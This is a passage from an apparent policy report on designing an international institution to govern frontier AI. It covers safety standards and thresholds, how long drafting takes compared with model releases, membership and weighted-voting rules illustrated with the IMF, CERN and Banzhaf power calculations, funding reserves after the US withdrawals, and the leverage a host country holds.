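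Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A user can reach a foreign model online or download an open one, and a customs officer can't tell by looking at a pump whether an uncertified model helped design it. Timber certification handles a similar problem by tracking wood through the supply chain. Trager and colleagues note that digital files can carry ownership marks, but expect that import rules for AI will need better ways to control software.

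A standard can also reveal secrets. If a company finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, the licensing threshold should fall, but explaining the change could alert rivals to the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could consider a standard recommended by a state without hearing the technical reasons, though they concede that such advice may be less persuasive. Other members would then have to trust a rule whose basis they couldn't examine, which conflicts with transparency to members.

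Rivalry between the major powers makes it harder to turn safety evidence into common standards. Trager and colleagues observe that the permanent members of the UN Security Council largely agree on nuclear proliferation and air safety, but their interests in AI differ. If certification determined access to markets, countries would have more at stake in every standard, as they did with ractopamine under the trade rules.

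### Current AI standards have no safety threshold

Such an organisation would so far have little to certify against. Most international AI standards describe how to manage risk. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers the management system, including policies, responsibilities and regular reviews. The ITU's report describes newer standards, including ISO/IEC 42005, which sets out an eight-step impact assessment, and ISO/IEC 42006, which covers the competence of those who audit AI management systems. A company can follow all of these standards and still decide for itself how much danger is acceptable.

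The older standards also fit frontier models poorly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) notes that existing standards for AI risk management predate general-purpose AI. Committees also update them less often than leading companies revise their safety frameworks, which explain how the companies will handle severe risks. These frameworks address those risks more directly, but their terms and practices are not yet harmonised.

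Work on testing now deals more directly with how models behave. Two standards in the ISO/IEC 42119 series refer to benchmarks from MLCommons, an engineering consortium. Singapore has proposed adding a part on generative AI that would cover benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Experts from more than 35 national bodies considered the proposal in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). A common method would make results from two laboratories comparable, but it wouldn't determine which results should stop a release.

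In June 2026 an American standards committee invited participants to help write a framework for the "unique risks" of frontier AI, such as helping people carry out cyber or biological attacks. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the framework as covering the full risk management process. Europe's draft standard on AI risk management, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May. Neither was a finished international standard for frontier models.

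No published international standard appears to set a level of danger above which a developer may not release a frontier model. The EU uses a numerical threshold to identify models that need attention. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties, but such a model can still be lawful and quite safe.

The gap may exist partly because broad committees are badly placed to fill it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups that could set standards and considers safety thresholds best set by like-minded states, namely the signatories of the Seoul Declaration on AI. It rates that group high on expertise and responsiveness but low on legitimacy. ISO's AI committee includes a much wider range of countries, but they would find it harder to agree on how much risk to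 accept.

Twenty-two leaders called for common standards on 21 September 2026 and asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when models cross defined capability thresholds. They did not specify the thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.

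The British government's AI Security Institute took a more gradual approach in October. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several safety practices and that risks were now appearing during development. A standard that applies only at release would miss those risks. The institute offered to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but said it was not trying to mandate requirements.

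Companies may be the first to set common standards. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported plan for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers under government supervision. In November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, joined governments in a declaration in Paris. They pledged to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), but the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. The declaration's opening, which the Dutch government published in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), calls for AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", again without ranking these aims.

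### Drafting time and model releases

Even a good threshold could be out of date by the time states adopt it. The research group Epoch AI tracks which model leads its index of AI capabilities. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, but the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The ITU's report says a standard typically takes 18 to 36 months to draft. At seven weeks each, about 11 to 22 models would hold first place in that time.

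These figures are rough, since a median is not an average and the pace may change. Each new leading model may be only slightly better than the last, so the standard doesn't become useless every seven weeks. But the improvements add up, and drafting is only part of the delay. If the text then took another 18 months to enter into force under a treaty, as SOLAS amendments often do, a rule based on today's models would first apply to models three and a half years newer.

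One remedy is to regulate the outcome and let developers choose how to achieve it. The hacking standard could require that a model give working attack code no more than once in 1,000 attempts made with the best attack methods known at the time of the test. That limit would still make sense for a new kind of model. But someone would have to keep an official list of tests, because "the best attack methods known" is too vague for an auditor to apply, and a developer could always claim that the tester had chosen an unfair one.

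That list could go in an annex with a faster amendment procedure, while the limit stayed in the main text. SOLAS similarly leaves the first chapter of its annex out of its faster tacit procedure. For AI, a technical committee could propose a new test that took effect after 60 days unless a third of members objected. Sixty days is only slightly longer than the median time a leader stays at the top, though the committee would also need time to design the test.

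A fast procedure can also weaken safety quickly. In 2020, the pandemic led the ICAO Council to consider amendments postponing a requirement for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders. The delay had practical reasons, but an AI company about to fail a test could offer equally practical reasons for dropping it. A treaty could let stricter tests take effect unless states object, and require a two-thirds vote to relax or remove a test.

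Some dangers require action in less than 60 days. After a passenger jet from Sharm el Sheikh crashed in the Sinai in 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from that airport without needing a decision from ICAO. An AI treaty that let its safety organ suspend projects could also let it suspend models already in use. Each suspension would require written evidence and end after 90 days unless the council confirmed it. The time limit would make it harder for a rival government to turn a false alarm into a permanent trade barrier.

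Permanent rules could also have expiry dates, so that members have to review them. But states that dislike a standard could then stall until it lapsed, and the years of delay over ractopamine show that states can stall for a long time. Keeping the limit in force and letting the test results expire would be safer. If a pass counted for only 12 months, a developer would have to take the current test to keep its certificate, so stalling would no longer help it. But the developer would have a strong reason to lobby for an easier test.

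## Membership, seats and votes

Governments settle much of an institution's later policy when they write its membership and voting rules. Mistakes in these rules are hard to correct because the states that gain from them often have enough votes to keep them.

### Who may join

A treaty can admit any state, only states that share certain values, or only states with a relevant capability. Open membership gives the rules the widest reach, but it lets in governments that have no intention of following them. A values test makes agreement easier, but it may leave out states whose cooperation matters most for safety. Under a capability test, a member might need to have a company that trains frontier models or a laboratory that can examine them. This would create a small, expert body, but most countries that use the models would be excluded and have no say over them.

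Even where any state may apply, existing members usually decide whom to admit. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires a unanimous decision to admit a new country, so one member can keep an applicant out. New members also pay a special contribution towards what older members have already spent on facilities. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* requires only two-thirds of the members to approve the terms of entry.

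An institution can also apply a values test by requiring countries to endorse a document before they join. The Global Partnership on AI has 46 members and is supposed to be open to others. Gabriela Ramos, who presented the OECD's AI Principles to the G20 in 2019, objected in Perfil (2026) that countries must endorse those principles to join, even if they had no part in writing them.

Membership rules tend to go with an institution's aims. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, examined this link in fifteen international AI instruments and institutions. The researchers, from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, scored how strongly each one emphasises certain principles (0, 0.5 or 1 per principle). They combined five of these scores into an index:

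orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can range from −2 to +3. The EU AI Act scored −2, while WAICO and a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies scored +2. A separate scale measured openness of membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body any state can join.

All eight Western and like-minded cases scored below zero on orientation, and none came close to universal membership. The African Union's AI strategy and the BRICS statement leaned towards sovereignty and development but included only limited groups of states. The UN's Dialogue and scientific panel, which the paper treats as one case, were open to all and scored zero. Only WAICO and China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative combined universal membership with a strong lean towards sovereignty and development. The initiative is a declaration, not an organisation, so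 Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first organisation to combine the two.

The position looks less distinctive on a close reading of the scores. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also universal and scored +1, below China's initiative by half a point, the smallest step in the coding. Guey and colleagues coded the cases themselves and had not formally tested whether independent coders would agree. They chose fifteen prominent cases from more than a hundred. They coded WAICO from China's proposal, before any state had signed the treaty, but coded several of the others from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific.

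The index is also a poor measure of safety priority because it subtracts safety from development, as if more of one meant less of the other. A body fully committed to all five principles would score +1, the same as UNESCO, and a score of zero could mean strong commitment to both sides or to neither.

Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, set no political condition for entry and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI. Ramos notes that all of WAICO's founders take part in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. This fits the first prediction but doesn't confirm it.

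The scores more firmly support the narrower finding that every case that leaned towards rights and safety had restricted membership. None of the four cases with universal membership scored below zero, so the fifteen cases include no ready model for a safety-first body open to every state.

### The 118 states outside

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 of the 193 UN members had taken part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had taken part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, declarations by the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, and the summit declarations of Bletchley and Seoul.

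Only the G7 countries had joined every initiative, and no other country could have, since one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The count of 118 countries that had joined none is more informative, especially by region. It includes 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 29 states in the UN's Western group had joined at least one. The count left out UNESCO's recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions, so it measures exclusion from smaller groups, not from all discussion of AI.

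The way such initiatives start is part of the explanation. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a pattern in which a few like-minded countries launch a project and add partners as the need arises.

The gap in formal participation between states has narrowed a great deal since 2024, because every UN member may now speak in the Global Dialogue. Around 100 states have also sent representatives to a Group of Friends on building AI capacity, and WAICO offers another way to participate. Influence may spread more slowly. In 2025, before the Dialogue first met, ITU wrote that a small number of countries still dominated agenda-setting and that more than 100 had no meaningful voice.

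### One state, one vote

The simplest voting rule gives each member one vote. The League of Nations used it in both its Assembly and its Council, according to a comparison of treaties by Knowledge Ecology International (2024). CERN's council follows the same rule, although its members pay very different amounts depending on their national income.

Giving members equal votes does not settle how large a majority must be, or whether it is counted from all members or only those voting. CERN's council normally decides by a simple majority of the states voting. The budget needs two-thirds of those voting, but starting a major new programme needs two-thirds of all members. If only 15 members of a 24-member council voted, 10 votes would carry the budget. A major new programme would need 16, so it would fail even if all 15 supported it, because an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

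CERN also gives payers some protection without giving them extra votes. Each member chooses which programmes to join and pays only for those. On most matters within a programme, only participating members vote. If a decision needs two-thirds of all members and directly concerns a programme, it also needs two-thirds of that programme's participants. A state loses its vote altogether if its debts exceed the total it was due to pay for the current and previous years, unless two-thirds of all members accept that it could not avoid falling behind.

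CERN member states generally vote only on the programmes they take part in. This works for particle physics, where a country outside a programme loses little by having no say in it, but it would work less well for AI. If ten states built a joint laboratory to develop frontier models, the other members would have few votes on how it was run, but a stolen or badly tested model could harm them all. CERN lets a non-participant vote when a decision directly affects another programme it has joined. An AI treaty could extend that exception to states that a decision endangers, although members would argue about which decisions qualify.

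Many equal-vote organisations rarely count votes. The WTO first seeks consensus, which only a member "present at the meeting" can block, by formally objecting. A state that could not send anyone is therefore treated as consenting. If consensus fails, each member has one vote, except the EU, which has as many votes as it has member states in the WTO. A majority of votes cast is normally enough, but an official interpretation of the trade agreements requires the support of three-quarters of the members.

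### Votes weighted by money

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives more votes to countries that contribute more money. Each member has a quota, which roughly follows the size of its economy and determines how much it pays in, how much it can borrow and how many votes it gets. Every member also gets an equal number of basic votes, which help small countries a little. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, reports that Ethiopia holds about 0.06 percent of quotas and 0.09 percent of votes. The United States has about 16.5 percent of votes.

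Most decisions of the IMF's Board of Governors need half the votes, but some important ones need 85 percent. The United States holds about 16.5 percent, so it is the only country that can block these decisions alone. The IMF fails the test of independence on such matters because it can't act when the United States objects.

Members of the ITER fusion project first seek consensus on most issues and, if they fail, cast votes weighted to reflect their contributions, according to treaty text reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts*. On one class of issues, the host must also agree.

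### How much a vote is worth

A country's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, notes that Luxembourg once had a vote in the Council of what is now the European Union but could never change a result. The other members' votes were always either enough without Luxembourg's or too few even with it.

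The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by how often its votes are decisive. A member is decisive in a group that has enough votes to win but would lose if that member left. The member's index is its number of decisive cases across all possible groups, divided by the total for all members.

Suppose five members, A to E, hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 votes, and a decision needs 60. D is decisive in three groups, which have enough votes only if D stays: A, C and D (65 votes), A, D and E (60), and B, C, D and E (60). Counted the same way, A is decisive in 11 groups, B in five, and C and E in three each. A therefore has 11 of the 25 decisive cases, or 44 percent of the power. C and D have 12 percent each, although C has 15 votes and D has 10.

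If the requirement rises from 60 votes to 61, the two groups with exactly 60 votes no longer win, and D is decisive only alongside A and C. E loses two cases in the same way. A still has 11 decisive cases, but the total falls to 21, so A's share rises to 52 percent. A also gains a veto, because the other four members have only 60 votes between them. Adding one vote to the threshold more than halves the power of the two smallest members.

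| Member | Votes | Power with 60 votes needed | Power with 61 votes needed | Power with 60 votes and three members needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 44% | 52% | 38% |
| B | 25 | 20% | 24% | 15% |
| C | 15 | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| D | 10 | 12% | 5% | 15% |
| E | 10 | 12% | 5% | 15% |

The last column shows a double majority, which requires 60 votes and at least three of the five members. A and B, with 65 votes between them, can no longer decide alone. A's power falls to 38 percent, and the other four members have equal power, although B has two and a half times as many votes as D.

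Petróczy calculated the index for all 191 IMF members. When a decision needs half the votes, the United States has 23.26 percent of the power, well above its 16.49 percent of the votes. Japan, China and Germany each have a slightly smaller share of the power than of the votes. When a decision needs 85 percent of the votes, all four countries have an index of 2.91 percent.

The United States has a veto despite that last figure. The figure arises because most groups that reach 85 percent only just do so, and losing almost any large member then takes them below the threshold. The index counts all these cases equally and adds nothing for the ability to block every proposal alone. It also treats every group of countries as equally likely, although allies often vote together. Petróczy cites work by Aleskerov and colleagues that allowed for political and regional ties and found that, at the 85 percent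 threshold, the group of countries represented by the Netherlands on the IMF's Executive Board had more power than the United States. The index is therefore best for comparing voting rules before anyone knows how members will align, and vetoes still need to be checked separately.

Thresholds are often easier to change than weights. Petróczy found that IMF members' shares of power would match their shares of votes most closely with a threshold of 58 or 60 percent, depending on how the difference is measured. At 58 percent, the United States would have 16.94 percent of the power. Decisions would also be harder to pass, because only about 26 percent of all possible groups of members could pass one, compared with roughly half under a simple majority.

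### Weights that fall out of date

Voting weights that were fair when governments agreed on them can soon become unfair. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Its share of IMF votes is about 6 percent. The United States also has a smaller share of IMF votes than of the world economy, but it chose to let its share fall as new countries joined. This reduced its financial commitment, and it made sure it kept its veto.

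Updating the voting weights takes years because the members that would lose votes have to agree. Even a change that keeps members' shares the same can stall. In December 2023, IMF governors with nearly 93 percent of the votes approved a 50 percent increase in quotas, in proportion to the existing ones, as Shalal reported for Reuters. Each member then had to consent to its own increase. By 29 October 2025, members with 72.78 percent of the quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*. In August 2026, Yaregal reported that the IMF's Executive Board had moved the deadline again, to 15 November.

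A state that can't get more votes may found its own institution. Many observers see China's frustration over its voting share elsewhere as one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4 percent of the votes. The Center for Global Development's *I Just Read the AIIB's Articles of Agreement* (2015) found that China could veto the choice of the bank's president but not individual projects. It could also veto a wider range of other decisions than is usual at such banks.

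An AI institution that weighted votes by computing power would face this problem sooner, because a country can build data centres in less time than its share of the world economy takes to grow fivefold. The treaty could require the weights to be recalculated automatically every two years. But members would then have a reason to overstate their computing power to gain votes, and to understate it to lower their dues or limit inspections.

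### Double majorities and reserved seats

A double majority lets both the main funders and the wider membership block a decision. According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*, three-fifths of the members, with 85 percent of the votes, must accept any amendment to the IMF's founding treaty. This prevents a few rich countries, or a large number of poor ones, from rewriting the treaty alone.

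CERN's Finance Committee, which advises the council on money, uses a double majority. Under the committee's current rules (CERN, 2022), a budget recommendation needs the support of two-thirds of the states voting. Those supporters must also provide at least 70 percent of the contributions of the states present and 51 percent of all contributions. An abstention counts as a vote against in the 70 percent test. Awarding a contract needs only a simple majority of states, so the largest contributors have no special power to steer business to their own companies.

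The council then takes the final decision with one vote per state. Formally, a coalition of small states could adopt a budget that the largest contributors had rejected in committee. But the coalition would know from the committee vote that these contributors object, and would be wise to negotiate. CERN thus keeps states equal in its highest body while letting financial contributions count in committee, where members work out a compromise.

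A treaty can also divide the seats on a council in advance. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank reserves nine of its 12 board seats for members from its region and three for members from elsewhere. The Center for Global Development calculated in 2015 that China, India, Russia and Germany would qualify for seats of their own, leaving the other 34 regional countries to share six seats and 19 countries from outside the region to share two. Each shared seat would represent, on average, fewer than six countries in the region and more than nine outside it.

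A country that shares a seat can have little say even if it has a vote in choosing the director. Petróczy's review of IMF research cites Woods and Lombardi, who found that most developing countries sit in large groups with limited influence, and Leech and Leech, who found that the same system gives too much influence to small European countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands. Rotating the director's post within each group would spread the influence, though directors would have somewhat less experience.

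An AI council could reserve some seats for states with frontier developers and others for states that mainly use their models, so that neither group could take every seat. The treaty would need rules for when a state moves from one category to the other. Experience with the label "developing country" suggests that this will cause disputes. China's income per person has been above the World Bank's threshold for discussing an end to loans every year since 2016, but China remains eligible to borrow. The US State Department calls China's designation as a developing country "inappropriate", according to the Congressional Research Service.

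### Equal votes and unequal influence

Suppose an AI institution has 150 members with one vote each, and 12 of its working groups meet at the same time. A large state sends 30 people, including engineers and lawyers, while a small state sends one diplomat who also covers trade and health. She can attend only one meeting, so her government is absent from the other 11. If the groups follow the WTO's definition of consensus, which requires only that no member present formally objects, they can agree on texts without her, and the texts will go to the plenary as the work of all members.

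The people who set the agenda and write the draft choose which options members can accept or reject when the plenary votes. The method of counting votes can also favour one side. Petróczy's review describes a simulation by Mayer and Napel of how IMF directors would choose a managing director from three candidates. The United States did best when the candidate with the most first choices won, while the other directors did better with a runoff or a comparison of each pair of candidates.

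Language adds to the disadvantage. If negotiators change "shall test" to "should test" in an English draft, they turn a duty into advice, and a delegate waiting for a translation may not find out until after the vote. Language also affects who becomes an expert. Okolo and Raji (2026) note in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that many of the top universities with AI degrees are in the United States and Britain, and that many of the courses are in English.

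The gap in technical skill may be the hardest to close. A delegate can vote on whether to allow a medical model that produces working attack code once in 1,000 attempts, but without a specialist she can't judge whether the testers tried hard enough for that rate to be reliable. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad, and richer countries can offer better pay and equipment. A government may train good advisers who then leave to join another country's delegation.

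Powerful states also have influence beyond their formal votes. A Congressional Research Service report cites several studies suggesting that American allies get better terms from the IMF than other borrowers. But a large state can neglect its seat. In June 2026, the United States had no Senate-confirmed representatives at the IMF or the World Bank. Civil servants were filling in, and they may carry less weight in negotiations, according to the same report.

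### Remedies

Remedies that change how votes are counted have the clearest support, because anyone can calculate their effect. A double majority makes power more equal in the five-member example, and a different threshold would do the same in the IMF. More basic votes would also help, but only partly. According to Petróczy's review, Leech and Leech found that restoring these votes to their 1946 level would improve the position of poorer countries but leave the United States with outsized power.

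Small states can also vote together. Leech and Leech calculated that if the EU countries combined their IMF votes in one bloc, American voting power would fall and the relative influence of smaller countries would rise. This approach depends on the bloc having enough votes. Strand and Rapkin, in the same review, tested several regional blocs and found that the United States stayed dominant in nearly all cases, while Asian countries struggled to match it even as a group. All these results concern formal voting power and assume that a bloc holds together, which it may not do when its members want different things.

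Blocs can share expertise as well as votes. The African Union, which has 55 members, adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 with help from dozens of experts. Okolo and Raji point out that the strategy classifies risks in its own way instead of copying the EU, and includes environmental damage and threats to African values. A small delegation can use such a position in a negotiation without having to write its own. The strategy shows that pooling expertise can produce a common text, but not that the text has changed a global decision.

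Some procedural rules limit control of the agenda. The chair of CERN's Finance Committee may not represent any member state while in office, and any five states can call an extra meeting. Members of CERN's council must receive a proposed treaty amendment at least three months before they discuss it. An AI institution could easily copy these rules, and three months' notice would give a small ministry time to find outside advice. Urgent safety measures would need much shorter notice.

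Paying for travel, interpretation and training addresses the causes of unequal influence more directly, but its effect is harder to measure. A better test than counting the delegates who attended would be to compare how often small states propose wording, and how often that wording stays in the final text, before and after they receive support. The institution would need to record who proposed what, and many delegations may prefer to leave that vague.

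### The case for and against equal votes

An organisation of all 193 UN members could pass a decision with 97 votes. The 118 states that had taken part in none of the seven initiatives could outvote all the states that had. They could require the states with frontier laboratories to share models that those states consider dangerous, or adopt a budget that others would have to pay. The losing states might refuse to comply, cut their payments or leave. A rule that most governments support does little for safety if the few governments that regulate the leading companies ignore it.

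Countries that fund an institution also have an argument for getting more votes. Petróczy's review describes a model by Blomberg and Broz in which rich countries contribute more to the IMF when their contributions bring them votes, because the votes give them more control over its policies. If the same holds for AI, equal votes could be fair but leave an institution with too little money for testing.

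The case for equal votes starts with the risks of AI, which all countries share. If a frontier model helps someone release a pathogen, the disease could spread to any country, regardless of its computing power. Countries that host developers also gain jobs, tax revenue and military advantages that others do not. Votes weighted by computing power would therefore give the most say to the governments with the most to lose from strict safety rules. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also argues on practical grounds that rules must be global to work, because incidents can involve several jurisdictions. It adds that control by any group of states will become less realistic as the technology spreads.

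States are also more likely to follow rules from an institution they consider fair. The Congressional Research Service says developing countries may be less willing to ask the IMF and similar bodies for help, or to take their advice, if they see these institutions as dominated by the West. This is a reason to give such countries more weight, though it doesn't prove that every vote has to be equal.

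The argument for tying votes to payment is strongest for the budget, where a contribution test like CERN's would protect the main funders. It is much weaker for safety standards, since paying more doesn't expose a country to more danger. For safety decisions, the treaty could keep one vote per state and require a simple majority to confirm a model's suspension and two-thirds to lift it early. A bloc with just over a third of the votes could then keep a harmless model off the market, which is another reason for suspensions to expire.

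## Money, host country and computing power

A state that loses a vote can still keep an organisation from acting on the result. It can stop paying, refuse visas to delegates if it is the host, or forbid its companies to supply the technology the staff use. It can do all of this without a seat on the council, and perhaps without being a member.

### Dues, gifts and ceilings

Every three years, the UN General Assembly sets the share of the regular budget that each member must pay. It bases this mainly on the member's share of world income, with discounts for countries that are poor or heavily in debt. The minimum share is 0.001 percent and the maximum is 22 percent. The maximum currently lowers only the United States' bill.

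The American share of the UN's budget was nearly 40 percent in 1946 and 25 percent in the 1990s, when Congress withheld money the country already owed and demanded a smaller share as a condition of paying. That pressure led the General Assembly to lower the share to 22 percent in December 2000, which made the UN less dependent on its largest payer. Other governments had already fixed their budgets for the following year, so Ted Turner, an American media owner, offered $34 million to cover the gap.

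In 1985 Olof Palme, Sweden's prime minister, suggested a ceiling of about 10 percent to protect the UN's independence. But with a low ceiling, other members, many of them poorer, have to make up the difference.

A ceiling on dues also does not limit voluntary contributions, which each donor sets from year to year. Suppose an AI institution receives 20 million in dues and 80 million in voluntary contributions. A state that pays 22 percent of the dues and half of the voluntary contributions provides 44.4 million, or 44 percent of all income, without breaking the rule. A treaty could apply the ceiling to total income instead. The institution would then have to turn down money in its first years, when it has few donors, so the limit might have to start high and fall over time.

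Donors who earmark their contributions influence which work gets done as well as the size of the budget. Voluntary contributions made up about 80 percent of the budget of the World Health Organization (WHO) and came from a few donors, according to GDN Online. In a 2025 finance paper, WHO reported that it had found 96 percent of the money for its core programmes but still had "pockets of poverty" in particular offices and areas of work. Money earmarked for one disease can't pay the staff who work on another. An AI institution would have a similar problem if a donor paid for tests of foreign models and gave nothing for tests of its own companies' models. The institution would have no staff to test those companies' models, even if the donor never forbade it.

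### The US withdrawals

The United States, WHO's largest funder, provided 18 percent of its funding and announced its exit in January 2025. It completed the withdrawal a year later, according to Bloomberg Government's *WHO to Cut Jobs Amid ‘Significant’ Funding Constraints* (2026). After the announcement, WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, as eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* reported. The New Arab's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows* (2025) reported a projected loss of 2,371 jobs, nearly a quarter of the workforce. Regional offices expected their budgets to fall by 14 percent, and Africa faced the largest regional cut, $153 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*.

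WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told members that the American exit and reductions in aid from other countries had left a gap of $560 million to $650 million in the money for salaries, according to Gulf Times' *US funding cuts created major budget gap*. He listed first the American refusal to pay assessed contributions for 2024 and 2025, which WHO was owed but had no means of collecting.

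Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* reports that unpaid dues reached $184 million and that, although the United States accounted for 75 percent of the 2025 arrears, another 46 countries had not paid that year's dues on time. WHO can suspend the vote of a member that doesn't pay, and Health Policy Watch's *Operational Risks Amidst WHO Cuts* counted nine countries under that penalty. The penalty may persuade a government to pay if it wants to stay in WHO, but not if it is leaving and has no use for its vote.

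The remaining members responded by approving a 20 percent increase in their dues, known as assessed contributions, in May 2025, the second in a row (WHO, 2025). Under a plan from 2022, these dues are to rise until they cover half of the core budget by 2030–31, up from 17 percent in 2024–25. Tedros told WHO's board in February 2026 that without the increases "we would have been in a far worse situation", and that WHO had found about 85 percent of its core budget for the next two years (UN News, 2026). The latest increase brings in about $90 million a year, but the planned budget was cut by about $550 million a year.

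In January 2026 the United States went much further and announced that it would stop taking part in and funding 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). They include the UN climate convention and the IPCC, according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026).

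Many of the UN entities have no membership treaty of their own to leave. IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* explains that withdrawal from these bodies means an end to participation or funding. The damage depends on what each body received from the United States. The IPCC has a small budget and relies on unpaid scientists, so it stands to lose expertise and access to data as much as money. An AI panel on the same model would be even more vulnerable if the country that left was home to most of the leading laboratories.

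### Calculating a reserve

A reserve gives an organisation time to find other payers before it has to dismiss staff. A simple estimate of the amount is:

reserve = largest payer's share × annual budget × years needed to replace the payer

If the annual budget is 100 million, the replacement time is 1.5 years and the largest payer provides 22 percent, the reserve is 0.22 × 100 million × 1.5, or 33 million. If the largest payer provides half, the reserve is 75 million. The last column below shows how long the organisation would need to save that much at 5 million a year.

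| Largest payer's share | Reserve needed | Years to save it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 million | 3 |
| 22% | 33 million | 6.6 |
| 50% | 75 million | 15 |

The estimate is cautious in assuming that no new money arrives until the 18 months are over. If replacement payments grew at a steady rate over the period, half the reserve would be enough. But the estimate also assumes that only one member leaves. If two members paying 22 and 20 percent left together, the organisation would need 63 million.

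For WHO, with $2.1 billion a year and one payer providing 18 percent of it, the formula gives a reserve of about $570 million. Even if WHO saved all of the extra $90 million a year from the latest rise in dues, it would need more than six years to build that reserve. A new institution is therefore most vulnerable in its first years. Its founders could pay in the reserve at the start, before any of them has a reason to threaten to leave.

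Many treaties also require a member to give a year's notice before leaving and to pay its dues for that year, but a departing member may not pay. The United States refused to pay WHO for 2025, its last full year as a member. It would therefore be a mistake for a treaty drafter to subtract those 12 months from the replacement time and so reduce the reserve for a 22 percent payer to 11 million.

### What a host can do

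An organisation signs a headquarters agreement with the state that hosts it. The agreement usually bars the police from entering the premises without permission, protects the archives, exempts the organisation from taxes and gives its staff immunity from lawsuits over their official work. Without these protections, a local court could freeze the organisation's bank account or order it to hand over confidential files. The host also promises to admit delegates and staff, including those from governments it dislikes.

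A host country may not keep that promise. Under its 1947 agreement with the UN, the United States may not impede travel by members' representatives and people the UN has invited, whatever the relations between the governments. In November 1988 the State Department nevertheless refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), who wanted to address the General Assembly in New York. It cited the PLO's links to terrorism and relied on a security reservation that Congress had attached when approving the agreement. The UN's legal counsel concluded that the United States had to admit him.

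The General Assembly then voted by 154 to two to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December. It could do this within weeks because the UN already had a large office there, in a country willing to let him in. An organisation with a single building would have had much more trouble. In September 2025, when the United States denied visas to Palestinian officials including President Mahmoud Abbas, the Assembly let him speak by video instead. But a delegate who can't enter the country misses the conversations outside the hall, and in an AI institution might also be unable to read test results that staff keep on an offline computer.

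Arbitration clauses give an institution only limited protection against its host government. In 1988, the US government tried to close the PLO's observer mission to the UN under a new anti-terrorism law. The International Court of Justice advised that the UN headquarters agreement obliged the United States to go to arbitration, but the government declined. The mission stayed open because a federal judge in New York ruled that the law did not apply to it. Treaty drafters can't count on every host country having courts that can overrule its government.

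An AI treaty could set a deadline for visas, guarantee the right to take part remotely and let the council meet in another country without the host's consent. It could also extend the protection of premises and archives to servers in a rented data centre. These clauses matter for any headquarters, including WAICO's in Shanghai. Governments have the most leverage to get them before they choose the host.

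### The prosecutor's mailbox

An organisation with a friendly host can still lose access to technology it buys from another country. The International Criminal Court is based in the Netherlands, one of its strongest supporters. The United States is not a member, and in February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, that barred American companies from providing services to him.

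In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (*Life under sanctions*). Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in contact with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both accounts can be true, since Khan could lose his mailbox while the court remained a customer. Microsoft did not say who had disconnected him.

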